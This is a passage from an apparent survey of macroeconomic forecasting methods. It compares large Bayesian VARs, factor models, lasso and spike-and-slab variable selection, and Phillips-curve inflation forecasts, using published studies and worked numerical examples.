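| Output | 1 | 0.650 | 0.606 | 0.555 | 0.508 | 0.523 |
| Inflation | 1 | 0.347 | 0.320 | 0.303 | 0.317 | 0.331 |
| Funds rate | 1 | 0.619 | 0.844 | 0.514 | 0.508 | 0.522 |
| Output | 4 | 0.744 | 0.615 | 0.609 | 0.572 | 0.542 |
| Inflation | 4 | 0.525 | 0.501 | 0.522 | 0.525 | 0.504 |
| Funds rate | 4 | 0.668 | 0.527 | 0.587 | 0.567 | 0.572 |

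These ratios are low mainly because the benchmark is poor. If the random walk applies to the transformed series, as such low ratios suggest, it predicts that this quarter's change in inflation will repeat. For a series that is pure noise around a constant, predicting the latest value gives twice the MSFE of predicting the average, so a model can reach a ratio of 0.5 just by predicting the average.

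In five of the six rows, the error of a 20-variable VAR with the Minnesota prior is 12 to 18 per cent lower than that of a three-variable VAR without shrinkage. Beyond 20 variables, accuracy levels off for inflation and the funds rate but keeps improving somewhat for output. The error in forecasting output a year ahead falls another 11 per cent between 20 variables and 168.

The selection prior makes the three-variable model about as accurate a year ahead as the 20-variable model for output, and more accurate for inflation and the funds rate. The same prior works badly with 20 variables, where its relative MSFE for the funds rate a year ahead is 0.881. The ranking of model sizes therefore depends on the prior.

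Koop picked the best model for each of the 12 combinations of target, horizon and window, once by MSFE and once by the whole forecast distribution. Three-variable models were best in nine of these 24 comparisons, and models with 20, 40 and 168 variables were best in five each. Each comparison means little by itself, because the margins were often small and he could not run every prior at every size. But it is hard to find a single best size in these results.

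The factor models, which added one or four lags of three factors to the three-variable VAR, never produced the most accurate forecasts. In the rolling test, the four-lag version required estimating 25 coefficients per equation from 40 quarters, and its relative MSFE for output a year ahead was 7.06. This looks like the same overfitting as in the 13-lag FAVAR, so it provides little evidence about how well factors forecast under suitable restrictions.

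Koop (2013), in *Forecasting with Medium and Large Bayesian VARS (replication data)*, concluded that the simple Minnesota prior typically forecasts well in medium and large VARs, which makes it attractive compared with priors that need far more computation.

### Density forecasts

A density forecast gives a probability distribution for the outcome instead of a single number. The usual score is the log predictive likelihood, the logarithm of the forecast density at the value that occurred. Higher scores are better, and a distribution of the wrong width lowers the score even if its centre is right. For example, if forecast errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, a correctly centred normal forecast with the same standard deviation scores −1.42 on average. The average score falls to −1.74 if the forecast's standard deviation is 2, and to −2.23 if it is 0.5.

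Koop found that large models with good point forecasts often had poor density forecasts, but this depended on how the models handled the error variances. The prior from the 2010 experiment requires estimating every variance and covariance of the errors, or 14,196 numbers for 168 variables. Litterman's original version takes each variance from a separate autoregression and sets the covariances to zero. The table shows total scores for forecasts one quarter ahead with the expanding window.

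| Target | Error variances | 3 | 20 | 40 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | all estimated | −206 | −192 | −187 | −224 |
| | fixed in advance | −212 | −205 | −206 | −202 |
| Inflation | all estimated | −201 | −196 | −210 | −322 |
| | fixed in advance | −191 | −182 | −201 | −185 |
| Funds rate | all estimated | −238 | −229 | −244 | −267 |
| | fixed in advance | −247 | −239 | −263 | −240 |

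For inflation with 168 variables, the version with fixed variances scored 137 log score points higher over 156 quarters, or 0.88 per forecast. On average, it assigned about 2.4 times as much density to the actual outcome, although its MSFE was only 14 per cent lower. With fixed variances, the 168-variable model scored about as well as the 20-variable one for all three targets, so size alone did not cause the other version's poor density forecasts.

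Koop attributed the low scores to distributions that were too wide, because the model had so many variances and covariances to estimate. The timing suggests that they were too narrow. The gap for inflation opened mostly in 1975–85 and in 2008, at the end of the sample, and a distribution that is too narrow loses most in turbulent years like these. If the distributions had been too wide, the gap should have opened mostly in calm years, when outcomes fall close to the forecast. Part of the gap, however, arose because the point forecasts also diverged in the early 1980s.

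### 22 and 44 variables for the euro area

Berg and Henzel (2014), in *Point and Density Forecasts for the Euro Area Using Bayesian VARs*, forecast quarterly euro-area inflation and output growth for 1991–2011 from rolling 15-year windows. They compared VARs of 22 and 44 variables with an autoregression and with shrunken FAVARs that drew their factors from the same series. They used revised data because no vintages exist from before the euro area was created in 1999.

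The first table shows root mean squared errors in percentage points, not annualized.

| Model | Inflation, 1 quarter | Inflation, 4 quarters | Output, 1 quarter | Output, 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| FAVAR, 3 factors from 22 series | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| FAVAR, 3 factors from 44 series | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| VAR, 22 variables | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
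| VAR, 44 variables | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.64 |

The 22-variable VAR beat the autoregression for output one quarter ahead, with a relative MSFE of about 0.65. It improved little on the autoregression for inflation and not at all for output a year ahead. Doubling the number of variables barely changed the point forecasts.

The second table gives average log predictive likelihoods for the same models.

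| Model | Inflation, 1 quarter | Inflation, 4 quarters | Output, 1 quarter | Output, 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | −1.80 | −1.72 | −1.61 | −1.98 |
| FAVAR, 3 factors from 22 series | −1.53 | −1.60 | −1.53 | −2.06 |
| FAVAR, 3 factors from 44 series | −1.48 | −1.59 | −1.56 | −2.07 |
| VAR, 22 variables | −1.68 | −1.78 | −1.67 | −2.34 |
| VAR, 44 variables | −1.87 | −2.00 | −1.90 | −2.79 |

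By this measure the VAR gets steadily worse as it grows, while the FAVAR hardly changes. Berg and Henzel inferred that adding variables to a large VAR helps only up to a limit.

One of their benchmarks casts doubt on this. They also ran the VAR with λ set almost to zero, which makes every forecast a constant growth rate, so the point forecasts are the same with 22 variables as with 44. Yet going from 22 to 44 variables lowered the score for inflation one quarter ahead from −1.87 to −2.14, and the score for output four quarters ahead from −2.32 to −2.72. The whole decline must therefore come from the way the model calculates forecast uncertainty.

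A likely cause is Berg and Henzel's formula for the forecast variance, which divides a sum of squared errors by T + n, where T is the number of quarters and n the number of variables. Under the distribution they state for the error variances, the divisor should be T + 1. With 60 quarters, dividing by T + n makes the forecast variance 26 per cent too small for 22 variables and 41 per cent too small for 44. Koop's working paper contains a similar formula. If the programs followed the printed formulas, some of the larger VARs' worse performance in both studies comes from a calculation error rather than from their size.

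A longer sample makes this mistake less important. When Berg and Henzel used an expanding window, the 22-variable VAR scored best of all their models on inflation, with −1.33 one quarter ahead and −1.25 four quarters ahead. Its scores for output a year ahead remained poor. With a rolling window, the VAR had also given too little probability to very low inflation and too much to high inflation, which the wrong width of the forecast distribution alone would not explain.

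Letting the data choose λ did not change the ranking. Giannone and colleagues, who developed that method, had tested it on small, medium and large models, but their large model had only 22 variables. In the euro area test, the method's error in forecasting output one quarter ahead was 0.44 with 22 variables and 0.49 with 44.

### A model that changes size

If the best model size varies over time, a forecaster could switch between sizes. Koop and Korobilis (2013), in *Large Time-Varying Parameter VARs*, built a system that does this with quarterly US models of 3, 7 and 25 variables. Combining the three sizes with seven degrees of shrinkage gave 21 candidates. Each quarter, the system forecasts with the candidate that scores highest on the predictive density it had given to past values of output, inflation and the interest rate. The score discounts older results by 1 per cent per quarter, so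 performance five years ago counts about 80 per cent as much as the latest.

The system selected the three-variable model for the calm years from 1990 to 2007 and the 25-variable model for most of the rest of the period. This pattern is plausible if the extra variables matter mainly in turbulent periods, but the evidence for it comes from only one long calm period. The table shows the MSFEs of fixed-size models relative to those of the switching system, for forecasts from 1975 to 2010. A number above 1 means that the switching system was more accurate.

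| Target | Quarters ahead | 3 variables | 7 variables | 25 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| | 4 | 1.03 | 1.07 | 1.06 |
| | 8 | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| Inflation | 1 | 1.03 | 1.08 | 1.01 |
| | 4 | 1.06 | 1.01 | 0.95 |
| | 8 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| Interest rate | 1 | 1.16 | 1.20 | 1.05 |
| | 4 | 1.20 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| | 8 | 1.11 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

One quarter ahead, switching between model sizes beat always using 25 variables by only 1 to 5 per cent. Among the fixed sizes, 25 variables were best for the interest rate at all three horizons, while three were best for output at the two longer horizons. The seven-variable model was the worst of the three in every one-quarter comparison, so accuracy did not rise steadily with size.

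All these models have drifting coefficients and changing error variances. Koop and Korobilis also tested versions with constant coefficients, which separate the effect of changing volatility from the effect of size. The table shows total log predictive likelihoods for the three targets jointly, one quarter ahead, relative to the switching system.

| Error variances | 3 variables | 7 variables | 25 variables |
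|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −47.4 | −58.3 | −50.3 |
| Changing | −6.2 | −20.9 | −17.3 |

Letting the variances change over time improved the density forecast score by 33 to 41 points at every model size. Going from three variables to 25 lowered the score by 3 points with constant variances and by 11 with changing ones. For density forecasts, letting the variances change therefore mattered much more than the number of variables. It did not always improve point forecasts. One quarter ahead, it lowered the 25-variable model's MSFE for the interest rate by about 5 per cent but raised it for output by about 7 per cent.

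Koop and Korobilis kept the computation manageable by estimating the variances as a moving average of recent squared errors. The equation-by-equation algorithm of Carriero, Clark and Marcellino can fully simulate changing volatility in systems with more than a hundred variables, which removes one practical reason for keeping such models small.

### Sizes in use and other reasons for a large model

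Most VARs that economists now call large are close in size to the 20-variable model of 2010. Carriero and colleagues used 18 variables in their study of specification choices, and the main versions of the euro area and model-switching studies used 22 and 25, respectively. Richard Crump of the New York Fed and his co-authors built a VAR of the US economy with 31 variables.

Forecast accuracy is only one reason to choose a model of this size. A central bank may need consistent forecasts of wages, house building, exports and bond yields, which a three-variable model cannot produce. It may also want scenarios, which are forecasts that assume a particular path for a variable. For a single assumed value, the calculation works like updating a nowcast, with the assumed value in place of the published figure.

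Suppose that forecast errors have a standard deviation of 20 per cent for oil prices and 1 percentage point for inflation, and that their correlation is 0.4. The weight on the oil-price error is then 0.4 × 1/20, or 0.02, so if oil costs 30 per cent more than the model predicts, the inflation forecast rises by 0.6 percentage points. The model must contain every variable in the scenario. The result describes what usually accompanies higher oil prices, but does not establish causation.

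Larger models can also change estimates of the effects of policy. Bańbura and colleagues measured how much of the error in forecasting the funds rate came from unexpected moves by the Federal Reserve. One month ahead, the share was 99 per cent with three variables, 93 per cent with 20 and 51 per cent with 131. Twelve months ahead, the shares were 46, 30 and 14 per cent. In a model with few variables, the Federal Reserve's response to news about housing or orders can look like a surprise because the model does not contain that news.

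The 20-variable and 131-variable models gave very similar estimates of how the variables they shared respond to a policy surprise. The larger model is useful mainly for estimating the responses of the other 111 series, such as construction employment or the price of services. A FAVAR can also estimate these responses, with far fewer coefficients.

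## Choosing a few predictors or keeping them all

Large VARs and factor models use every series in the panel. A forecaster with a single target can instead let the data pick a few predictors and drop the rest. Economists call the resulting model sparse, and call a model dense if it gives many predictors small weights. Sparse models are appealing partly because they seem to show which variables matter. In macroeconomic data, however, the chosen variables are much less stable than the forecasts.

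### The lasso

The most popular selection method is the lasso, which the statistician Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996. It chooses the coefficients β to minimize

(sum of squared errors) + κ × (sum of absolute βs),

where a larger κ means a heavier penalty. Ridge regression penalizes squares instead. Under ridge, cutting a coefficient from 0.1 to 0 lowers the sum of squares by only 0.01, so there is little to gain from removing a small coefficient completely. The lasso charges the same price per unit however small the coefficient is, and this is why it sets some coefficients to exactly zero.

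If the predictors are uncorrelated and each has a sum of squares of 1, the lasso moves every least-squares coefficient towards zero by κ/2 and drops the predictors whose coefficients reach zero. With κ = 0.2, coefficients of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.05 become 0.40, 0.10 and 0. A ridge penalty that also shrinks 0.50 to 0.40 would shrink the other two to 0.16 and 0.04.

Bai and Ng (2006), in *Forecasting Economic Time Series Using Targeted Predictors*, mention two drawbacks of the lasso. It cannot select more predictors than there are observations, and it tends to keep only one series from a highly correlated group, chosen more or less arbitrarily. The elastic net, which adds a ridge penalty to the lasso penalty, reduces both problems.

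### Two nearly identical series

An invented example shows how arbitrary the choice can be. A forecaster has two standardized predictors, total payrolls and private payrolls, with a correlation of 0.98. In 120 months of data, the target has a correlation of 0.51 with total payrolls and 0.50 with private payrolls. A data revision swaps these two correlations and changes nothing else. In the latest month, the standardized value is 1.1 for total payrolls and 0.9 for private payrolls. The lasso penalty in the table takes 0.1 off a single coefficient, and the ridge penalty ν is 12.

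| Method | Coefficients before revision (total, private) | Coefficients after revision (total, private) | Forecast before | Forecast after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.51, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Lasso | 0.41, 0 | 0, 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Ridge | 0.28, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

The revision moves each correlation by 0.01, and the lasso switches from one series to the other. Its forecast changes by 0.08, which is small next to a typical forecast error of about 0.86. But anyone who had concluded that the selected series was the one that matters would have to reverse that conclusion after the revision.

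A Bayesian who considers only the two single-predictor models, and gives them equal prior probability, assigns total payrolls a probability of about 69 per cent before the revision and 31 per cent after it. If the model could include only one of ten nearly identical series, each would get about 10 per cent. None would look important, although the group as a whole clearly is.

### Choosing series before extracting factors

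Bai and Ng used selection as a first step towards a factor forecast. Ordinary principal components take no account of the target, and neither does Boivin and Ng's screening by error correlation. Bai and Ng kept only the series that help to predict the target, which they called targeted predictors, and extracted the factors from those. The simpler version has three steps:

1. For each series, regress the target h months ahead on a constant, four lags of the target and that series.
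2. Keep the series if its t-statistic, the coefficient divided by its standard error, is larger than a chosen threshold.
3. Extract principal components from the series that remain, and use them in a diffusion index forecast.

The first step includes lags of the target because a series is useful only if it adds something to an autoregression. But it tests each series separately, so it can select many near-duplicates, and a small change in the data can move a series across the threshold. Bai and Ng therefore also tried the lasso and the elastic net, which rank all the series together, and kept the top-ranked series.

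Bai and Ng tested the method mainly on US inflation, for which factor forecasts had brought smaller gains than for industrial production and other real variables. They found that targeting improved on the usual diffusion index forecasts at every horizon. Adding the squares of the series, to allow for nonlinear links, often helped further. The heaviest screening worked best for inflation one month ahead, which is very volatile.

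A few series, notably housing starts and interest rates, helped to predict inflation at all horizons. The other selected series changed with the horizon and the sample period. Bai and Ng saw this as a reason to choose the panel anew for each forecast. But the payroll example suggests that some of the changes are swaps between series that carry the same information. Extracting factors from the selected series makes such swaps fairly harmless, because no single series gets much weight.

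### Testing whether economic data are sparse

The lasso produces a sparse model whether or not the economy is sparse, so its output can't settle the matter. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2017), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, designed a prior that allows both answers. With standardized predictors, each coefficient is

- zero with probability 1 − q, or
- a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²γ² with probability q,

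where σ² is the error variance. Statisticians call this a spike-and-slab prior. The inclusion probability q sets how many predictors enter, and γ sets how large their coefficients tend to be. At q = 1 the model is a ridge regression.

The data determine both numbers. Giannone and colleagues gave q a uniform prior between 0 and 1, and did the same for the share of variance that the k predictors explain,

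R² = qkγ²/(qkγ² + 1).

Suppose R² is a quarter, so qkγ² is one third. Then γ has to be about 0.26 if five of 130 predictors matter, 0.11 if 30 matter, and 0.05 if all 130 matter. Using fewer predictors and shrinking their coefficients are therefore alternative ways to avoid overfitting. A method that selects without shrinking can avoid overfitting only by using fewer predictors, so it will find a sparse model almost by construction.

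In simulations with 100 predictors and 200 observations, the posterior for q usually centred near the true share of non-zero coefficients, but it was too low when the predictors explained only 5 per cent of the variance. When all 100 predictors mattered, the lasso kept far too few of them. The test could also indicate too many predictors if a few useful ones are highly correlated with a large set of useless ones, because a combination of the useless ones can stand in for them and make the data look dense.

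Giannone and colleagues then applied the prior to six well-known data sets.

| Target | Possible predictors | Observations | Most likely q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of US industrial production | 130 | 659 months | about 0.23 |
| GDP growth across countries, 1960–85 | 60 | 90 countries | near 1 |
| US stock market return above Treasury bills | 16 | 68 years | 1, but nearly any value fits |
| Returns on individual US stocks | 144 | about 1.4 million | intermediate |
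| Murder rates in US states | 284 | 576 | near 0 |
| US court rulings on government takings of property | 138 | 312 | near 1 |

Only the murder data are clearly sparse. One predictor, squared income, entered the model 65 per cent of the time, and the next most frequent entered about 10 per cent of the time.

For industrial production, a q of 0.23 implies a model with about 30 of the 130 series. The posterior spread over many different sets of series, and none was systematically left out, whereas a fixed set of 30 would have had inclusion probabilities close to 1 and the other 100 series probabilities close to 0. Giannone and colleagues suggest that this is partly due to collinearity, since many of the series carry similar information. Some series stood out more when they looked only at low values of q, so a researcher who insists on a small model will see larger differences in importance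 between series than the data support.

### What the spread means for forecasts

A forecaster can be unsure which series belong in the model without being equally unsure of the forecast. In the payroll example, the two candidate models use different predictors but give nearly the same forecast. The best response is to average over many models, and Giannone and colleagues tested how much this helps. For industrial production, they estimated the model on data up to the end of each year from 1969 to 2013 and forecast the following twelve months.

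Forecasts averaged over models with at most five or ten predictors were generally less accurate than forecasts averaged over all models, except for murder rates. Using only the most probable small model usually made the forecasts even less accurate. The lasso and several related methods beat the average over all models in only a few cases, and by small margins.

For industrial production, the best single model had a mean squared forecast error about 20 per cent lower than the full average. But Giannone and colleagues found it by looking at the forecast errors themselves, so nobody could have chosen it in advance, and part of its lead must be luck.

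These tests kept the panel at 130 series throughout, so they don't show that 130 series forecast better than 20. They don't contradict factor models either. A model in which the target depends only on the first principal component is sparse in components but dense in series, because that component is a weighted average of all the series.

### How much the prior decides

Fava and Lopes (2020), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, re-estimated the model on five of the six data sets and argued that the prior favours dense models. Including a predictor with a tiny coefficient barely changes the fit, so the model can't distinguish between including it and leaving it out, and inclusion probabilities come out too high. In the cross-country data, one predictor entered the model 62 per cent of the time, although its coefficient was as likely to be negative as positive.

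Fava and Lopes also added two columns of random numbers to each data set. These random predictors entered the model 71 and 48 per cent of the time in the stock market data, and 56 and 55 per cent in the cross-country data. The rates were lower in the industrial production data, at 12 and 21 per cent, but 21 per cent is close to the average for the real series. Fava and Lopes drew only one pair of random predictors per data set, so another draw could give different numbers.

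Next, Fava and Lopes replaced the normal distribution for the included coefficients with a Student-t distribution, which has fatter tails. With the fattest tails they tried, only seven of the 130 predictors of industrial production had an inclusion probability above 50 per cent. For the court rulings, the number fell from 106 to 30 out of 138. An economist could reasonably call a model with seven predictors sparse, but a 50 per cent cut-off tends to leave out similar series because the inclusion probability is spread across them. Fava and Lopes did not compare forecasts, and they agreed with Giannone and colleagues that economists shouldn't assume sparsity without evidence.

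The same argument exists for VARs. Gruber and Kastner (2022), in *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs*, compared priors in a model of 21 quarterly US series and found that priors that favour sparsity lead to sparser posteriors. The Minnesota prior was the densest. The horseshoe, one of the priors that shrink each coefficient by a separate degree, was at the sparse end. The table shows total log predictive likelihoods for all 21 series one quarter ahead, relative to the standard Minnesota prior, for models with four lags.

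| Prior | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota, tightness fixed in advance | dense | 0 |
| Minnesota, tightness estimated | dense | +18 |
| Horseshoe, same overall shrinkage for all coefficients | sparse | −39 |
| Horseshoe, overall shrinkage set separately for own and other lags | sparse | +54 |
| Selection prior (narrow or wide distribution for each coefficient) | sparse | −55 |

The best prior and the two worst are all sparse. Treating a variable's own lags differently from those of other variables, as Litterman had done, raised the horseshoe prior's score by 94 points, far more than the 36 points between the best sparse prior and the best dense one. The Minnesota prior with estimated tightness scored about as well as the best sparse priors until the financial crisis of 2007–08, but worse afterwards.

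The better horseshoe prior may also be the safer choice. In Gruber and Kastner's simulations with 200 observations, its coefficient error was 1.76 when the true model was sparse, against 4.13 for the Minnesota prior with estimated tightness. When the true model was dense, the horseshoe's error was only slightly larger, at 2.10 against 2.00. They got the most reliable results by averaging the forecasts of sparse and dense models with weights based on past accuracy, which was almost never worse than using any single model.

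### Coding choices that change the answer

Whether a model is sparse can also depend on how the researcher codes the variables. Suppose three regions have the same average growth and a fourth grows faster. A regression measures each region relative to a baseline region. Only one coefficient differs from zero if the baseline is one of the three similar regions, but three do if it is the fast-growing region. The choice of baseline doesn't affect least squares predictions, but it changes the lasso's because the lasso penalizes three nonzero coefficients in the second case instead of one.

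The same problem comes up with interest rates. If only the gap between the ten-year and three-month rates helps to predict output, a model needs one coefficient when the panel includes the gap as a series, but two, with opposite signs, when it includes only the two rates.

Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard (2023), in *The Fragility of Sparsity*, measured the consequences in three published studies. One was about whether the deaths of white soldiers in the Second World War opened semi-skilled jobs to Black workers in the American South. The original method, which selected control variables by their t-statistics, gave an estimated effect of 0.548 with a standard error of 0.167 under the original coding. Changing the baseline state and year, and which redundant controls were dropped, gave estimates from 0.242 to 0.657. Least squares with all the controls gave 0.118 under every coding. In a study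 of abortion and crime, there were about three trillion equally valid ways to drop the redundant controls.

Kolesár and colleagues also tested the assumption of sparsity directly, and the tests tended to reject it in all three studies. They recommend ordinary least squares unless the number of controls is close to the number of observations. That advice is of little use to a forecaster with 130 series, a dozen lags of each and 659 months, who has more predictors than observations. The three studies also each estimate a single effect, whereas a forecast can stay the same even when individual coefficients change. But the results are a good reason to distrust a list of selected variables if the researcher hasn't justified how the variables were coded. Of the 47 papers using such methods that Kolesár and colleagues surveyed, 76 per cent did not describe the coding well enough for a reader to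 reconstruct it.

### Two predictors of US inflation

A newer method tries to keep near-duplicates out. Kapetanios, Sarafidis and Ventouri (2026), in *Model Selection in High Dimensional Linear Regression using Boosting with Multiple Testing*, add predictors one at a time:

1. Regress the target on each candidate separately, along with any variables that the researcher always includes.
2. Find the candidate with the largest t-statistic, and admit it only if the statistic exceeds a threshold that rises with the number of candidates.
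3. Test the remaining candidates again with the admitted one in the regression, and stop when none of them passes.

The high threshold is necessary because about ten of 200 useless series would pass an ordinary 5 per cent test by chance. A standard correction for 200 tests raises the required t-statistic from 1.96 to about 3.7. Retesting keeps out duplicates because a second payroll series adds almost nothing once the first is in the regression.

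An older method, OCMT, admits every candidate that passes at a given stage. Kapetanios and colleagues applied OCMT and boosting with multiple testing to 31 years of US air pollution data. Boosting with multiple testing added only one series, building permits in the Midwest, with a coefficient of 0.24. OCMT added that series and nine others. After allowing for the fixed controls, eight of the nine had correlations with Midwestern permits above 0.91 in absolute value. The coefficient on Midwestern permits rose to 2.66, and the coefficient on national permits was −9.29.

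The inflation forecasts used 200 quarterly US series from FRED-QD. The table shows how many series each method selected over the full sample to predict next quarter's change in inflation, and that method's MSFE relative to a forecast that inflation stays at its current rate. MCP and SCAD are variants of the lasso that penalize large coefficients less.

| Method | Series selected | Relative MSFE, next quarter | Relative MSFE, average of next four quarters |
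|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting with multiple testing | 2 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| OCMT | 8 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Lasso | 3 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| MCP | 9 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| SCAD | 28 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| AR(4) | none | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Boosting with multiple testing picked the real money supply (M2 divided by consumer prices) and the three-month Treasury bill rate. It used two series on average and gave the best forecasts one quarter ahead. For average inflation over a year, the larger models did better, and SCAD, which used 11 series on average, was best. None of the methods predicted the quarterly change in inflation two quarters ahead better than a forecast of no change.

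OCMT, MCP and SCAD also selected real M2, and MCP and SCAD selected the Treasury bill rate. The lasso chose neither. The agreement on real M2 is less informative than it looks, because growth in real M2 equals money growth minus inflation. These regressions included no past inflation, so part of real M2's predictive power may come from the inflation it contains.

Kapetanios and colleagues tested this specification by adding past changes in inflation to the regressions. On a slightly shorter estimation sample, adding one past change lowered their method's relative MSFE for the next quarter from 0.62 to 0.57. With two, the relative MSFE rose to 1.23, and the method selected only 1.3 series on average. So a small change in the fixed part of the model made the best one-quarter forecasts in the table less accurate than a no-change forecast. All these results are based on 36 forecasts, so a few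 large errors could account for much of the reversal.

### Whether the data can show which variables matter

Selection methods can find the right variables if the signal is strong and the candidates are distinct. In simulations with four true predictors, Kapetanios and colleagues recovered exactly those four in 89 per cent of samples in the median design. But the predictors in those simulations explained 75 per cent of the variance, compared with roughly 5 to 50 per cent in the six data sets of Giannone and colleagues.

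Fava and Lopes simulated weaker signals, with 68 observations and 16 candidate predictors, of which three mattered. When those three explained 78 per cent of the variance, the spike-and-slab model included them almost every time and hardly ever included the others. At 28 per cent, it also included two irrelevant candidates more than half the time. At 9 per cent, one irrelevant candidate looked almost as important as two of the true predictors, and the model rarely included the third, which had the largest true coefficient.

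The data in a panel like FRED-MD mostly can't identify which individual series are useful, because the signal is often weak, many series are near-duplicates, and a few hundred months are too few to separate them. The data are more informative about how much shrinkage a model needs, and they may show which kinds of series are useful, such as housing or interest rates. A forecaster can check this by comparing forecasts with and without a whole group, so that no near-duplicate within the group can replace a missing series.

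## Inflation, activity and the stability of the gains

Forecasts from large data sets improved most on simple rules in the 1970s and early 1980s. Since then, their advantage has mostly disappeared for inflation. For real activity it has shrunk and remains mainly in forecasts a few months ahead. The relations between series also change over time, which is a particular problem for models that need long samples to estimate many coefficients.

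### An index of activity as a predictor of inflation

In the 1990s, many economists forecast inflation with a Phillips curve, an equation in which low unemployment predicts rising inflation. Unemployment is one measure of economic activity, and Stock and Watson (1999), in *Forecasting Inflation*, tested whether other measures predict inflation better. For each month from 1970 to 1996, they forecast US inflation over the following twelve months, first using unemployment and then replacing it with each of 189 other indicators.

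The best predictor of inflation was an index of activity, the first principal component of 61 series such as output, employment, sales and housing starts. Its forecasts of consumer prices became less accurate when combined with forecasts based on interest rates or money. Individual indicators were less reliable. An index of new orders from purchasing managers was a better predictor than unemployment in 1970–83 but not in 1984–96, while a survey of consumer expectations was better than unemployment only in the later period.

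Unemployment itself became less useful for predicting consumer prices. The table compares the unemployment-based Phillips curve with an autoregression for the consumer price index and the consumer spending deflator, a broader price measure.

| Target | Period | RMSFE, percentage points | MSFE relative to autoregression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer price index | 1970–83 | 2.4 | 0.79 |
| Consumer price index | 1984–96 | 1.4 | 1.02 |
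| Consumer spending deflator | 1970–83 | 1.9 | 1.00 |
| Consumer spending deflator | 1984–96 | 1.0 | 0.94 |

The errors fell by more than 40 per cent for both targets, yet the one large gain over the autoregression vanished.

### Last year's inflation as the forecast

Atkeson and Ohanian (2001), in *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?*, used an even simpler benchmark, which predicts that inflation over the next year will equal inflation over the past year. None of the Phillips curve forecasts they tested was more accurate than this benchmark over the previous 15 years, and the forecasts were no better than a coin flip at predicting whether inflation would rise or fall.

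Stock and Watson's 2008 survey, *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts*, describes the design. Atkeson and Ohanian tested 264 specifications on 1984–1999, using three measures of inflation, various lags, and either unemployment or the Chicago Fed National Activity Index, a published version of the 1999 activity index, as the predictor. The relative RMSFE ranged from 0.99 to 1.94, or a relative MSFE of 0.98 to 3.76. The Federal Reserve staff's Greenbook forecasts also did worse than the rule.

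Part of this result comes from a better benchmark. The 1999 study also included a no-change forecast, whose MSFE for consumer prices in 1984–96 was 2.44 times that of the Phillips curve. But that forecast used the latest month's inflation at an annual rate, which is very noisy. Averaging over a year cancels most of the noise.

The result also depends on the period. According to the 2008 survey, Sims found that the rule forecast poorly in 1979–83, and Fisher, Liu and Zhou found that Phillips curves beat it in 1977–84. Gavin and Kliesen found that factor forecasts beat the rule over 1983–2007, with relative RMSFEs of 0.88 to 0.95. Clark and McCracken warned that some of the apparent deterioration could be due to chance, since 1990–2003 contains only 14 non-overlapping one-year forecast periods.

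Stock and Watson then ran 192 forecasting procedures on five measures of US inflation and concluded that Phillips curve forecasts are more accurate than univariate ones in some periods and less accurate in others. A study's results therefore depend on which years it covers.

### A trend whose speed changes

In 2007 Stock and Watson proposed a model that explains why different simple rules work in different decades. It splits quarterly inflation π_t into a trend τ_t and noise η_t:

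π_t = τ_t + η_t, with τ_t = τ_{t−1} + ε_t.

The variances of ε_t and η_t can both change over time. The forecast for every future quarter is the current estimate of the trend, which is a weighted average of past inflation.

The weights depend on how fast the trend moves. Suppose the variances are constant. If the variance of the trend's quarterly changes is half that of the noise, the best estimate gives the latest quarter and the previous estimate a weight of 0.5 each. If it is only a twentieth of the noise variance, the latest quarter gets a weight of 0.2, and the forecast draws on several years of data.

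Trend inflation moved a lot in the 1970s and early 1980s and much less afterwards. Atkeson and Ohanian's rule, which gives each of the last four quarters a weight of 0.25, is close to the model's forecast for 1984–1999 but reacts too slowly when the trend changes quickly. A steadier trend also leaves less for other variables to predict. If most of the remaining movement is noise, even a perfect measure of economic activity can't improve the forecast much.

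People have forecast inflation more accurately than most models. In 2013, Jon Faust and Jonathan Wright compared 17 types of inflation forecast, including a Phillips curve, a VAR with interest rates and an average over models with 77 different predictors. According to the summary in *Latent Variable Phillips Curve* (Bargman, Medda and Sharma, 2026), only the Greenbook and two surveys of professional forecasters reliably beat a univariate benchmark. From the current quarter to four quarters ahead, even the surveys had an RMSFE less than 20 per cent below that of a naive forecast, and so an MSFE less than 36 per cent below.

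Ang, Bekaert and Wei had also found that surveys nearly always beat their best univariate model over 1985–2002. They suggested that professional forecasters notice structural change before it shows up in regression estimates.

### How errors and gains can fall together

Antonello D'Agostino, Domenico Giannone and Paolo Surico reported in 2006 that forecasts of both inflation and real activity had become much less accurate relative to naive forecasts since the mid-1980s. They found this decline using 131 monthly US series and three statistical methods, and found it again in the Greenbook and the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The ridge, lasso and principal components forecasts of De Mol and colleagues likewise beat a random walk easily before 1985 but hardly at all afterwards.

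The US economy became much calmer in the same years. A calmer economy can reduce every forecaster's errors and also remove the advantage of a large model. In an invented example, the naive forecast is the target's average. The large model captures the predictable part of the target, but estimating its coefficients adds an error equal to one-eighth of the unpredictable variance.

| | Turbulent period | Calm period |
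|---|---|---|
| Variance of the predictable part | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| Variance of the unpredictable part | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| MSFE of the naive forecast | 10.0 | 1.8 |
| MSFE of the large model | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Relative MSFE | 0.45 | 1.00 |

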